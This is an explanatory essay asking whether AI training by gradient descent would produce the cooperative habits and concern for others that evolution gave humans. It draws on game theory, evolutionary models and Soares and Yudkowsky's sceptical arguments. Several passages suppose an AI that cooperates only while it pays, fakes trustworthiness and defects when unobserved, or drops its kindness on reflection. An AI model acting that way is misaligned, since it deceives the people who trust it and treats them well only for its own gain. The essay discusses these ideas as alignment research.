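# Would gradient descent find the cooperative shortcuts that evolution found in humans?

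## What is a cooperative shortcut, and what exactly is being asked?

A cooperative shortcut is a habit, rule of thumb or feeling that makes an agent cooperate without calculating whether cooperating is in its interest in the case at hand. Much human cooperation works this way. People keep promises, take turns and share food out of trust, guilt, sympathy or a sense of fairness, and they seldom stop to work out what they will gain. For example, a woman who finds a stranger's wallet might return it without considering whether anyone is watching or whether there might be a reward.

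Natural selection gave humans these shortcuts. Engineers build today's AI systems with gradient descent instead, and some writers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doubt that it would find the same shortcuts even under similar pressures. They argue against the hope, described in Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural*, that an AI system which develops among other agents and is rewarded for playing nicely will come to care about others much as humans do. If the system instead cooperates only by calculation, it will treat humans well only as long as doing so benefits it.

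### Calculation, shortcut and concern

Nobody can tell from a returned wallet why the finder returned it. Imagine three finders. Ana returns the wallet because there is a camera above the bench and the owner may pay a finder's fee. This is calculated cooperation, which means that she cooperates only because, and only when, she works out that it benefits her. Ben returns it because that is what one does with a lost wallet. Keeping it would make him feel like a thief, and he has never weighed the matter further, so he is using a cooperative shortcut. Carla returns it because she pictures the owner cancelling his cards and searching for his keys, and she wants to spare him that. She has a terminal concern for him, which means that she cares about his welfare for its own sake.

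Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone is really like Carla. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives what it treats as the standard account of the dispute. Defenders of altruism hold that people sometimes act from an "ultimate desire" for another person's well-being, while egoists hold that every ultimate desire is self-interested. Both sides agree that people often help each other.

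Suppose cheating is safe because there is no camera, witness or fee, and the wallet holds only untraceable cash. Ana keeps it. Ben and Carla still return it, Ben out of habit and Carla out of concern for the owner. Ben's habit depends on familiar cues, while Carla responds to what happens to the other person, so two other cases can tell them apart. In the first, the clerk at the lost-property office pockets whatever people hand in, and both Ben and Carla know it. If Ben's habit is strong enough, he may hand the wallet in anyway and feel fine about it, but Carla looks for the owner. In the second, a small shop's software refunds a purchase twice. This looks nothing like a lost wallet, so it may not trigger Ben's habit, but Carla sends the money back because the shopkeeper would otherwise lose it.

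The boundary between Ben and Carla is blurrier in real people. Sympathy makes people help without calculating, so it counts as a shortcut, but it also makes them care about the person they help. *Niceness is unnatural* describes kindness as something that helped our ancestors have more children and that humans then came to value as an end in itself. But a shortcut can also work without concern for anyone. A person can follow a rule of thumb like "Never keep what isn't yours" while disliking everyone it protects, and an AI system might likewise acquire the rule without the concern.

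Alain Cohn and colleagues tested something close to the wallet case in 40 countries (*Science*, 2019). A member of the team, posing as a passer-by, handed over a wallet he or she claimed to have found, and the researchers recorded whether the recipient contacted the owner. According to a summary from the University of Michigan, people in 38 of the 40 countries were more likely to report a wallet with money in it than one without. The overall rates were 51% and 40%, and the rate for a large sum, tested in only three countries, was 72%. If recipients had only weighed the cash against the effort of writing to the owner, more money should have led to fewer reports. Michel André Maréchal, one of the researchers, attributes the result to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, which is Ben's motive.

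There was also some sign of Carla's motive. In some of the countries, the researchers varied the wallet's contents, and more recipients wrote to the owner when it held a key. A stranger's key is worthless to whoever finds it, so, as PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* points out, returning it benefits only the owner. This is only a hint, since a key might also make the wallet look more like something people return. The study doesn't rule out Ana's motive either. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, observes that the supposed passer-by had apparently already decided not to keep the money, which may have prompted the recipients to be honest. He had also seen whom he gave the wallet to, so the recipients were not quite unobserved.

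Cooperation without calculation is easy to find outside experiments. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) remark that good friends grant favours without asking questions, whereas people who cooperated only to earn favours in return should check what they would lose and gain every time. People even seem to value this lack of calculation. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) start from the observation that we place more trust in those who do good without considering in detail what they stand to lose.

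### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The standard two-party case is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. Each player chooses to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (inform). The table lists the row player's points first.

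| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and sucker (S = 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same problem.

In a single round with someone you will never meet again, if the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So defecting is better either way. If q is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The difference is 1 + q, so defecting earns you between one and two points more on average, whatever you believe about the other player. The same holds for them. Two players who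 reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move.

Repetition changes the incentives, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. Suppose that after each round there is a probability w of another, and that your partner plays a strategy called GRIM, which means cooperating until you defect once and then defecting forever. If you always cooperate, you expect 3/(1 − w) points. If you always defect, you get 5 points in the first round and 1 in every round after it, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). The totals are equal at w = 1/2. At w = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, while at w = 0.2 they earn 3.75 and 5.25. So a purely selfish player has good reason to cooperate with such a partner when the relationship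 is likely enough to last. Taking turns exploiting each other would not beat steady cooperation either, since it averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

This changes if the players know which round is last. A calculating player defects in that round because no later rounds depend on it. Both players can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher nevertheless found that two of their colleagues, who played a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, did not defect in every round. With the payoffs in the table, a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would earn each player 300 points, and a hundred rounds of mutual defection only 100. John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, suggested that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. If he was right, the colleagues'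 cooperation needn't have come from a shortcut, because they could have been calculating only a few moves ahead.

Ana defects in the single round, cooperates in the open-ended game if she expects punishment and a long enough relationship, and defects in a last round she can see coming. Ben may well cooperate even in the single round, and if he does so against Ana he gets 0. Carla's choice depends on how much she cares about the other player. If she values each point the other player receives at a fraction a of one of her own, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3a to her and defecting is worth 5, so she needs a of at least 2/3 to cooperate. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5a and defecting is worth 1 + a, so she needs only 1/4. A Carla who cares half as much about the other player as about herself would therefore cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator.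 Terminal concern has to be fairly strong to guarantee cooperation in this game.

### Selection and training

Natural selection and gradient descent are both optimizers, processes that search for better-scoring designs. In natural selection, a population changes because its heritable variants leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose an inherited temperament makes some people easier to trust, so they find allies more readily and raise 2.2 children on average, while others raise 2. If children take after their parents, the ratio of the trusted type to the other type will be almost seven times higher after twenty generations than it was at the start. This can happen without anyone trying to be trustworthy or knowing that it helps.

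Gradient descent changes the parameters of a neural network, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers a measured error or raises a reward. To lower an error, each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. For example, a very simple network might multiply its input by a single parameter, currently 1. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, but the network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so a step with η = 0.01 raises the parameter to 1.16 and lowers the squared error to about 13.5. Training a large language model repeats this kind of step with billions of parameters at once.

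Developers of language models usually start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, most of it written by humans. Given "She found the wallet and gave it", the model assigns a probability to every next word, and gradient descent raises the probability of the word the human author wrote, perhaps "back". Post-training then adjusts the model using examples, preferences or rewards. For example, people might compare two replies to a user who asks whether to keep a wallet he has found, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the one they preferred.

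Reinforcement learning is training from rewards for what the system does, without a correct answer to copy. It can be part of post-training, or it can train an agent that has never seen a word of text. Suppose such an agent plays single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners who cooperate half the time, whatever the agent does. Defection earns it 3 points on average and cooperation 1.5, so training makes defection more probable. The agent itself never does this arithmetic, because the training process has in effect done it already. An agent that learns to cooperate in the repeated game may likewise do no calculation and have only a reflex that fits the rewards it met in training. Finding out how far that reflex resembles Ben's habit would require pairing the agent with a partner it will never meet again.

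### Rediscovery and inheritance

The question of whether gradient descent would find the cooperative shortcuts has two readings. On the rediscovery reading, the question is whether anything like trust, guilt or fairness would appear in agents that start from random parameters, see no human behaviour and learn in a world full of social dilemmas. This rules out human text, human raters who prefer the kinder answer, and a reward that includes a bonus for sharing, since the engineer who wrote that bonus would have supplied what the experiment was meant to look for. Evolution itself may not be a reliable source of kindness. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that a second run of primate evolution would reliably produce kindness and true friendship again.

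On the inheritance reading, the shortcuts already exist in people and have left traces throughout their writing. The question is whether a model that learns to predict this text acquires the habits themselves or only the ability to describe them and imitate them on request. Pretraining text includes both people who return what they find and people who steal, and a good predictor has to be able to continue either kind of story. How the model behaves when it acts on its own behalf is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on post-training.

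Sceptics sometimes run the two readings together. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page from If Anyone Builds It, considers universal kindness far less likely to appear spontaneously in an AI whose development was directed at "solving synthetic challenges and predicting human text" than in a society of evolved aliens. Training on synthetic challenges raises the question of whether gradient descent would rediscover cooperative shortcuts, while training on human text raises the question of whether a model would inherit them, and the answers could easily differ. A language model that cooperates in a single-round prisoner's dilemma may have learned to do so from human writing, so its behaviour is poor evidence that gradient descent would find the habit unaided. Likewise, if agents trained without human data learn to defect, that doesn't show what a language model has absorbed from a few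 trillion words by people who mostly cooperate, or at least approve of cooperation.

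## Why did evolution give humans shortcuts instead of calculation?

Biologists have several explanations of how helping others can leave an animal with more descendants. Most of them would also apply to an animal that calculated the benefit of each favour, so they don't explain why humans so often help without calculating.

### Why helping can pay

A gene can spread by making its carriers help relatives, who often carry copies of the same gene. Biologists call this kin selection, and in 1964 William Hamilton condensed it into a rule: selection favours helping when rb > c. In this rule, c is how many fewer offspring the helper has, b is how many more the recipient has, and r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). If helping means the helper has one fewer child and the recipient has three more, a gene for helping spreads when the recipient is a full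 sister, since 3 × 1/2 is more than 1, but not when she is a first cousin, since 3 × 1/8 is less than 1. Kinship produces assortment, meaning that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

Direct reciprocity is the exchange of favours within a pair, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A favour costs the giver c and brings the partner b, and w is again the probability of another round. If the partner never forgives a defection, always helping beats cheating when wb > c.

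In indirect reciprocity, third parties who know about a favour reward the helper. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that this works only when everyone has reliable, public knowledge of who did what. Otherwise, people who share the same norms can disagree about who deserves help, and cooperation can break down.

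Ana, who found the wallet, could follow all of these rules by calculation. She would help her sister, stay loyal to her neighbours and return wallets when gossips were watching. To explain why selection didn't produce people like her, theorists have pointed to the mistakes she would make, the time she would spend calculating and the impression she would give others.

### Guessing wrong

Suppose you lose 1 point by helping a stranger and gain 10 if a lasting relationship develops. You can't tell whether you will meet this person again. If p is the chance that you will, helping earns 10p − 1 points on average and refusing earns 0, so helping is the better choice whenever p is above 10%. The threshold is low because helping someone you never see again loses only 1 point, while refusing to help a future friend forfeits a net gain of 9.

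Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated the evolution of agents facing this problem in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. Each population had 500 agents and evolved for 10,000 generations. In every generation, the program paired the agents at random and gave each pair either a single prisoner's dilemma or a repeated one. Before choosing, each agent saw a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, but the ranges for the two kinds of game overlapped. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying their partner's last move, while agents that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents that earned more had more offspring.

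In one set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate beliefs the evidence allowed, and selection could change how likely they were to cooperate when they believed a game would last only one round. This probability started near zero, in line with textbook reasoning. In a typical run, the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, half the games lasted one round, and an agent who believed it was in a one-round game had a 16% chance of being wrong. Agents with this belief evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. When clearer evidence cut the chance of error to 7%, agents in the ten-round version still cooperated 47% of the time.

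Suppose an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 3. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation earn each player 20 points, while always defecting against tit for tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing later. If an agent thinks the game will last only one round but has a 16% chance of being wrong, cooperating gives it a 0.16 probability of gaining 17 points, worth about 2.7 on average, and a 0.84 probability of losing 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice, as long as the partner is likely to cooperate too.

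In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection could change how much evidence they needed to believe a game was single. They evolved to need a lot of evidence, and with the same modest payoffs, they cooperated in about 60% of the games that really were single and defected in only 1% of the repeated ones. Generosity failed to evolve mainly where reciprocity itself gave no advantage, for example when repeated games lasted two rounds on average and the benefit was less than twice the cost. It still evolved when agents accidentally defected in one of every twenty attempts to cooperate.

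Selection had little left to produce in these simulations, however, because the programmers supplied tit for tat and the first generation already cooperated whenever it believed that a game would repeat. The agents also had only two strategies. If they could have defected once and then made amends with a forgiving partner, a wrong guess would have harmed them less. Zefferman rejected the explanation in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation* and interpreted the model as an illustration of the benefits of a psychology adapted to following norms. Delton and Krasnow (2014) defended the explanation in a commentary, where they claimed an independent replication.

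Even if the result stands, it explains generosity better than it explains shortcuts. Ana would do the calculation and cooperate too if there were a 16% chance of meeting again. There must be another reason people don't do the calculation.

### The price of thinking

One reason is that thinking takes time and attention. Suppose the chance of meeting the stranger again is 60%, and you could find out for certain whether you will. If you always help, you earn 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points on average. If you find out first and help only when you will meet again, you earn an average of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 points, minus the value of the time and attention you spend checking. So it's worth checking only if that time and attention is worth less than 0.4 points, because checking saves you one point 40% of the time.

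Bear and Rand (2016) put this trade-off into an evolutionary model in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*. A proportion p of encounters have future consequences, so an agent does better by cooperating if its partner also cooperates. The rest are one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Intuition doesn't reduce an agent's payoff, but it gives the same response in both kinds of encounter. Deliberation reveals which kind it is, but reduces the payoff by an amount that varies at random. Each agent inherits an intuitive response, a response to each kind of encounter after deliberation, and a limit on how much payoff it will give up to deliberate.

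Only two strategies are stable in this model. One is to always defect without deliberating. The other is to cooperate by intuition, deliberate when this uses up no more than c(1 − p) of payoff, and defect if the encounter turns out to have no future. The second strategy is stable when p > c/b. With the stranger's payoffs, these formulas again give the 10% and the 0.4. If the amount used up by deliberating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then at p = 0.6 such agents deliberate in 40% of their encounters and so cooperate in 60% of the single games. At p = 0.9, they cooperate in 90% of them.

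Checks can also be wrong. Suppose finding out about the stranger is free, but the answer is right only nine times in ten. You then help in 90% of the lasting cases, which earns 0.6 × 0.9 × 9 = 4.86, and in 10% of the others, which loses 0.04. The total, 4.82, is less than the 5 you would earn by helping everyone. A free check would have to be right more than 93% of the time to be worth using. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, found the same effect when they added errors to the earlier model. Agents deliberated less when deliberation was unreliable, and stopped altogether when encounters with a future were common enough. They also gave intuition some free information about the kind of encounter. If most encounters had a future, selection still favoured agents who ignored this information and cooperated in every encounter.

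The shortcut in this model need not be cooperative. Defecting without thinking is stable for every value of p, because an agent who cooperates among defectors gains nothing. When cooperation has a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, intuitive cooperation is stable once p exceeds 0.25, but Bear and colleagues calculate that selection favours it over defection only from about 0.3. The result also depends on how the cost of deliberation varies. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, show that other distributions of this cost can produce agents whose first impulse is to defect and who cooperate after working out that it is in their interest.

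In all these versions, the shortcut saves effort or avoids mistakes. If deliberation took no effort and were always right, the agents in Bear and Rand's model would deliberate every time and never cooperate in a game played only once.

### Partners who watch how you decide

Other people may punish calculation even when it is accurate and takes little effort. Hoffman and colleagues model this with a game. In each round, player 1 receives an envelope with the size of the temptation to defect written inside. The temptation is usually small but occasionally large. She can look inside or leave the envelope shut before cooperating or defecting. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

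Suppose that player 1 earns 1 in every round in which she cooperates, and that the chance of another round is 0.9, so a lasting relationship is worth 10 to her. The temptation to defect is 2 in 80% of rounds and 20 in the rest. If she looks and sees 20, she will defect, because 20 is more than 10. Suppose also that player 2 gains 1 when player 1 cooperates and loses 5 when she defects. A partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low then brings player 2 an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 a round, which is worse than having no partner, so player 2 leaves anyone who looks. Player 1 therefore does best to cooperate without looking, because the relationship is worth 10 and defecting once without looking is worth only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 on average.

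Hoffman and colleagues show that, in general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if the relationship is worth at least as much as the average temptation, while cooperating after looking requires it to be worth at least as much as the largest temptation. When the relationship's value falls between the two, only those who don't look can be trusted. The researchers also started simulated populations from thousands of random mixtures of strategies, and not looking often took over in this range, although some populations ended in universal defection.

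People do seem to judge others in this way. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) in which participants thought better of people who returned a lost wallet at once than of people who hesitated. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the argument to games without repetition, where someone who ignores the payoffs is a more attractive partner. But the argument only works if others can tell when someone is looking at the payoffs. Hesitation, questions about the cost and a quickened pulse can give a person away. Someone who could calculate without showing any of these signs would be trusted and could still defect when it paid.

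The economist Robert Frank gave a related account in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), arguing that emotions commit people to choices that self-interest would later make them abandon. Someone in love stays when a more attractive partner comes along, and someone with a temper takes revenge even when it leaves them worse off. Both seem irrational at the moment of choice, but the person in love finds a partner more easily and the person with a temper suffers fewer insults, provided that others can recognise the emotion beforehand.

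The prisoner's dilemma table shows how this could work. Suppose honest people can recognise one another by checking, which lowers each one's payoff by 0.5. They pair up and earn 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, which leaves the cheats to play each other for 1, so honesty spreads. Once more than five-sixths of the population is honest, trusting a random partner earns more than 2.5, so honest people stop checking. Cheats then do well until checking is worthwhile again. The population therefore stays near a mixture, and Frank also expected honest people and cheats to coexist.

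Hoffman and colleagues report the objection to Frank that evolution could produce people who are visibly in love today and leave tomorrow. Their own model makes a weaker assumption, that nobody can look while seeming not to, but this also fails if someone is a good enough actor.

These accounts would produce different kinds of cooperators. A habit like Ben's of returning what he finds is enough to avoid errors, as in Delton's account, or save effort, as in Bear and Rand's. If partners care about motives, selection can favor someone like Carla, whose concern for the other person doesn't depend on what she gets out of it. Hoffman and colleagues argue that authentic altruism can evolve this way, because people trust those who attend only to the benefits to others. Sympathy could also have come from the way people model other minds, which wouldn't require anyone to be watching.

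### How firm is the human evidence?

If people are inclined to cooperate until deliberation overrides the impulse, they should cooperate more in a single game when they must decide quickly than when they have time to think. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), a set of ten studies whose design researchers have since adapted for language models. Participants in groups of four could keep their money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each dollar in the pot returned only 50 cents to the giver, so keeping it paid better. In one of the studies, some participants had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the hurried participants gave about 15 percentage points more of their money. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*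 points out that this result contradicts a long philosophical tradition in which people are selfish by impulse and become social through self-control.

In 2017 Bouwmeester and colleagues published a registered replication of that study by 21 laboratories, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group again gave more, by about 10 points. But roughly two-thirds of the people told to hurry had missed the deadline. Excluding them can create a difference where there is no effect, because only the quick deciders remain in the hurried group, and they may be more generous anyway. When the researchers compared everyone as assigned, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less. In the original study's data, the same comparison showed the hurried group giving 8.6 points more.

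Counting everyone removes this bias, but it also dilutes any real effect, since most of the people told to hurry didn't. If hurrying had raised giving by 10 points in the third who managed it, the overall difference should have been about 3.5 points, but the replication found no sign of that.

The meta-analyses also disagree. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 experiments with more than 17,000 participants. People gave 17.3% more in single games when the experimenters encouraged intuition, but there was no significant difference in games where cooperating could earn them more. Bear and colleagues cite both findings in support of their model. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with about 29,000 participants and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer detectable without the six experiments that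 told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. Telling people to follow their emotions may make them feel sympathy, or suggest what the experimenter hopes to see, so those six experiments are poor evidence about what people do when they don't have time to think.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports improved tests that support the hypothesis. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure made people more selfish, and suggests that a cooperative habit still takes a little thought, because people first have to recognise that an unfamiliar situation resembles a familiar one. On present evidence, hurrying people has at most a small and unreliable effect on how much they cooperate.

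This counts against the view that people are generous on impulse and selfish on reflection, but it is weaker evidence against shortcuts in general. Many people cooperate in anonymous single games, even when defecting is in their self-interest, and they may still do so after ten seconds of thought because thinking doesn't remove the habit. Ben could think about the wallet all afternoon and still feel that keeping it would make him a thief. Carla might even become more generous if she spends the time picturing the owner.

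The variability also suggests that evolution may not have fixed which behavior the shortcut produces. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, which Rand and colleagues proposed to explain their results, people make a habit of whatever usually benefits them in daily life. *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* uses this idea to explain the inconsistent experiments, since people who have mostly done well by defecting will intuitively defect. According to Evonomics, people learn to cooperate by default under institutions that reward cooperation, and then carry that habit into situations where it doesn't benefit them.

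If this is right, selection gave humans a capacity to form social habits, along with feelings that may favour some habits over others, and people learn much of the rest from experience. Reinforcement learning already forms habits from whatever earned reward, so the hard part of rediscovering cooperation through gradient descent may be creating an environment that rewards it in the right way. Experiments on hurried donors provide very little evidence about where concern for others comes from.

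### The conditions to look for

The models largely apply whether or not genes are involved. Hoffman and colleagues note that the equation behind their simulations describes reinforcement learning and the imitation of successful people as well as natural selection. We can therefore look for the same conditions in an AI system's training environment, though no single model needs all of them.

- Agents meet the same partners again, recognise them and remember what they did. The meetings continue for long enough, and the benefits are large enough, that wb > c.
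- Agents can't reliably tell a single meeting from the start of a long relationship, or an unobserved act from an observed one. A clear signal that the game is ending removes the reason to be generous just in case.
- Working out what pays costs something in reward, or goes wrong often enough to be worse than a simple rule. An agent that can calculate accurately for free gains nothing from a shortcut of this kind.
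- Partners can see how an agent decides as well as what it does, faking is difficult, and they can refuse to deal with an agent that calculates.
- Some cooperation already exists when training starts, or cooperators meet each other more often than chance would have it. Universal defection is stable in both the envelope game and Bear and Rand's model, and Delton's agents began with tit for tat.

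## Why might gradient descent find something else?

Soares made the sceptics' case in *Niceness is unnatural* in 2022, and he and Yudkowsky returned to it in 2025, in the online supplement to their book. They don't set it out in numbered steps, but the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Many designs could do the work that kindness did for our ancestors, which was to win them allies and trust.
2. Which design a search process finds depends on the optimizer, the architecture of the minds it shapes, the environment, and the order in which those minds acquire their abilities.
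3. AI training differs from human evolution in all four respects.

So we shouldn't expect AI training to find the human design. (Soares also argues that an AI might discard its kindness once it examined its own motives, but that is a separate matter from whether training would produce any.)

This conclusion has a weak version, that kindness might not appear, and a strong version, that it won't. The weak version is easy to support. It requires only that gradient descent could reach at least one other design, and that training differs enough from evolution that the human case guarantees nothing. The strong version also requires that training almost never ends at the human design or anything close to it.

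Counting the alternatives can't establish that premise. Suppose a hundred designs, including the human one, would keep an agent on good terms with its partners. If training were equally likely to end at any of them, it would find the human one 1% of the time. But if 90 runs in every 100 end at the same design, the chance of finding the human one is 90% if it is that design and at most 10% if it isn't. Differences between training and evolution can't establish the premise on their own either, because a difference could make kindness more likely.

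Soares and Yudkowsky switch between the two versions. Soares says he isn't claiming that AIs will definitely lack empathy, and *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page from the book's supplement, distinguishes "most likely" from "guaranteed". Another page, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, calls it "pretty predictable" that gradient descent won't find the same solutions as evolution.

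### Other ways to win trust

Someone who had only seen human arms might expect a robot arm to be full of blood. If Anyone Builds It uses this example to show how misleading a single case can be. Human arms contain blood mostly because of what is easy for evolution to build, and a robot arm runs on electricity. But robot arms do have joints, because a rigid arm needs them to reach around things. Kindness could be a result of what was easy for evolution to build, like the blood, or something that cooperation requires, like the joints.

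*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that a mind could get the benefits of curiosity without being curious. People investigate odd things because they enjoy finding out. A mind without that enjoyment could estimate what a piece of information is worth and investigate when the estimate is high enough. It could also allow for discoveries whose value nobody can foresee, by checking how often investigating odd things has been worthwhile in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same holds for honor and friendship, so a mind could keep its allies without valuing either, by working out what that requires.

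That mind would be Ana, who does better than Ben in the evolutionary models only if her calculations are accurate and take little effort. This might be true of a superintelligence, the kind of mind Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing. But a system partway through training calculates badly, and it may pick up habits at that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this can happen. They imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because this once served some other goal, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows that language models may turn some useful strategies into ends in themselves, as humans did. But they claim that an AI's ends will be different from ours.

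There is some evidence for joints. Soares notes, in his opponents' favor, that psychopaths haven't taken over the human population. If pretending to care worked as well as caring, we might expect selection to have replaced most Carlas with good actors long ago. This suggests that kindness is hard to beat among humans, who are fairly good at spotting people who don't really care about them. It is weaker evidence about agents that decide whom to trust in other ways.

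Soares names three such ways, the first of which is a record of honesty. In the envelope game, the temptation to defect was large in one round out of five. An agent that gives in to every large temptation has about a 1% chance of a clean record after twenty rounds (0.8²⁰), so a clean record is good evidence that an agent can be trusted. But if the temptation is large in only one round out of a thousand, the same agent has a 98% chance of a clean record. A record can therefore replace kindness when large temptations are common, but not when they are rare and giving in to one would be ruinous.

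Agents could also let others see how they decide. For example, two programs might play a single prisoner's dilemma in which they can read each other's code. Both follow the rule "Cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of me, and otherwise defect." They both cooperate, and each gets 3 points. If a programmer replaces one of them with any different program, the other defects and the replacement gets at most 1 point. Cooperation is therefore stable without kindness or repeated play.

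This is good support for the first premise, but trained networks are much harder to read than a one-line rule, and each player has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that is running. Players who can read each other also still need a reason to cooperate. Anyone who could read Ana's mind would see that she defects when it benefits her. They would prefer a partner with a fixed commitment, and Carla's concern for others is one kind of commitment. Frank's account and the envelope game both depend on people being able to read each other to some extent, so making minds easier to read might favor kindness instead of replacing it.

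The last substitute is to merge with potential allies. Two agents could become one agent whose goals give weight to what each of them wanted. In the prisoner's dilemma, a merged pair would care about the total score, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect, so it would have no reason to defect. AI systems could perhaps merge this way, though humans can't. But each agent would first have to trust the other to be honest about what it wants, so merging doesn't remove the problem of trust. An agent in training also can't learn to merge unless its environment offers the option. Of the three substitutes, a good record is probably the easiest for today's training methods to find.

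Kindness also comes in many versions. Soares asks how much of another agent's goals a kind agent adopts, how long its patience lasts, which kinds of cheating it notices and how it protects itself from fakers. Small differences can have large effects. Two players who follow GRIM, a strategy that never forgives a defection, cooperate just as well as two forgiving players until one of them makes a mistake. If each has a 1% chance of defecting by accident on every move, they have only a 13% chance of still cooperating after a hundred rounds.

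An unfamiliar version of kindness would still be a cooperative shortcut, so this point doesn't show that gradient descent would fail to find one. The point does give people a reason not to rely on whatever gradient descent finds. Soares observes that power corrupts humans, and suggests that a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody knew to guard against.

### What evolution found more than once

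Most animals are not kind in the way that humans can be. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that lions routinely kill the cubs of others so that they can have more cubs themselves. Many other animals do the same, including some primates. Natural selection shaped these species too, and their brains are made of much the same kinds of cells as ours. If they lack our concern for strangers, that concern seems to depend on details of how a species lives, as the second premise says.

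Cooperation has evolved many times. Ants and termites separately evolved colonies in which most members work instead of breeding. Vampire bats share blood with roost-mates that have failed to feed, and lionesses nurse one another's cubs. None of these animals checks whether rb > c before it helps, so their behavior counts as a cooperative shortcut.

So the animal evidence suggests different answers for Ben and Carla. Evolution has repeatedly produced cooperative habits in animals that benefit from cooperation but can't calculate those benefits. It has much more rarely produced a concern that can extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction when they discuss aliens. They suggest that a species whose members were as closely related as ants in a colony could work together very well without the general sense of alliance that benefited our ancestors.

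Evidence from animals can't help either side much further, because natural selection shaped every animal. Comparing lions with humans can show the effects of a different environment and body under the same optimizer, but not the effects of replacing natural selection with gradient descent.

Kaj Sotala is more optimistic in *The preference fulfillment hypothesis* (2023). He proposes that people constantly simulate what others want, and that a small addition to this machinery makes them value others getting it. He notes that few people expected a large network with enough training data to acquire such a sophisticated grasp of language. He suggests that most mental abilities may be fairly easy to develop, and that evolution found them for that reason. The wish to fulfil other people's preferences might be similarly easy to develop.

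A blind search tends to find easy things before hard ones. But language models learned from text that humans had already written, so their success shows that gradient descent can absorb language, not that it would have invented it. By analogy, this gives more reason to hope that models will inherit kindness from human text than that they will rediscover it. The human example may also be misleading, because only a species that cooperates well could debate kindness. Humans would be having this debate whether such species were common or extremely rare.

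Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's social instincts work, objected in the comments on Sotala's essay that the small addition is the difficult part. A system that predicts people well must represent what they want, but a successful con man does this too, so something still has to turn that knowledge into a motive to help them. Sotala replied that he didn't know which combination of architecture and reward would do it, and that he was proposing a place to look.

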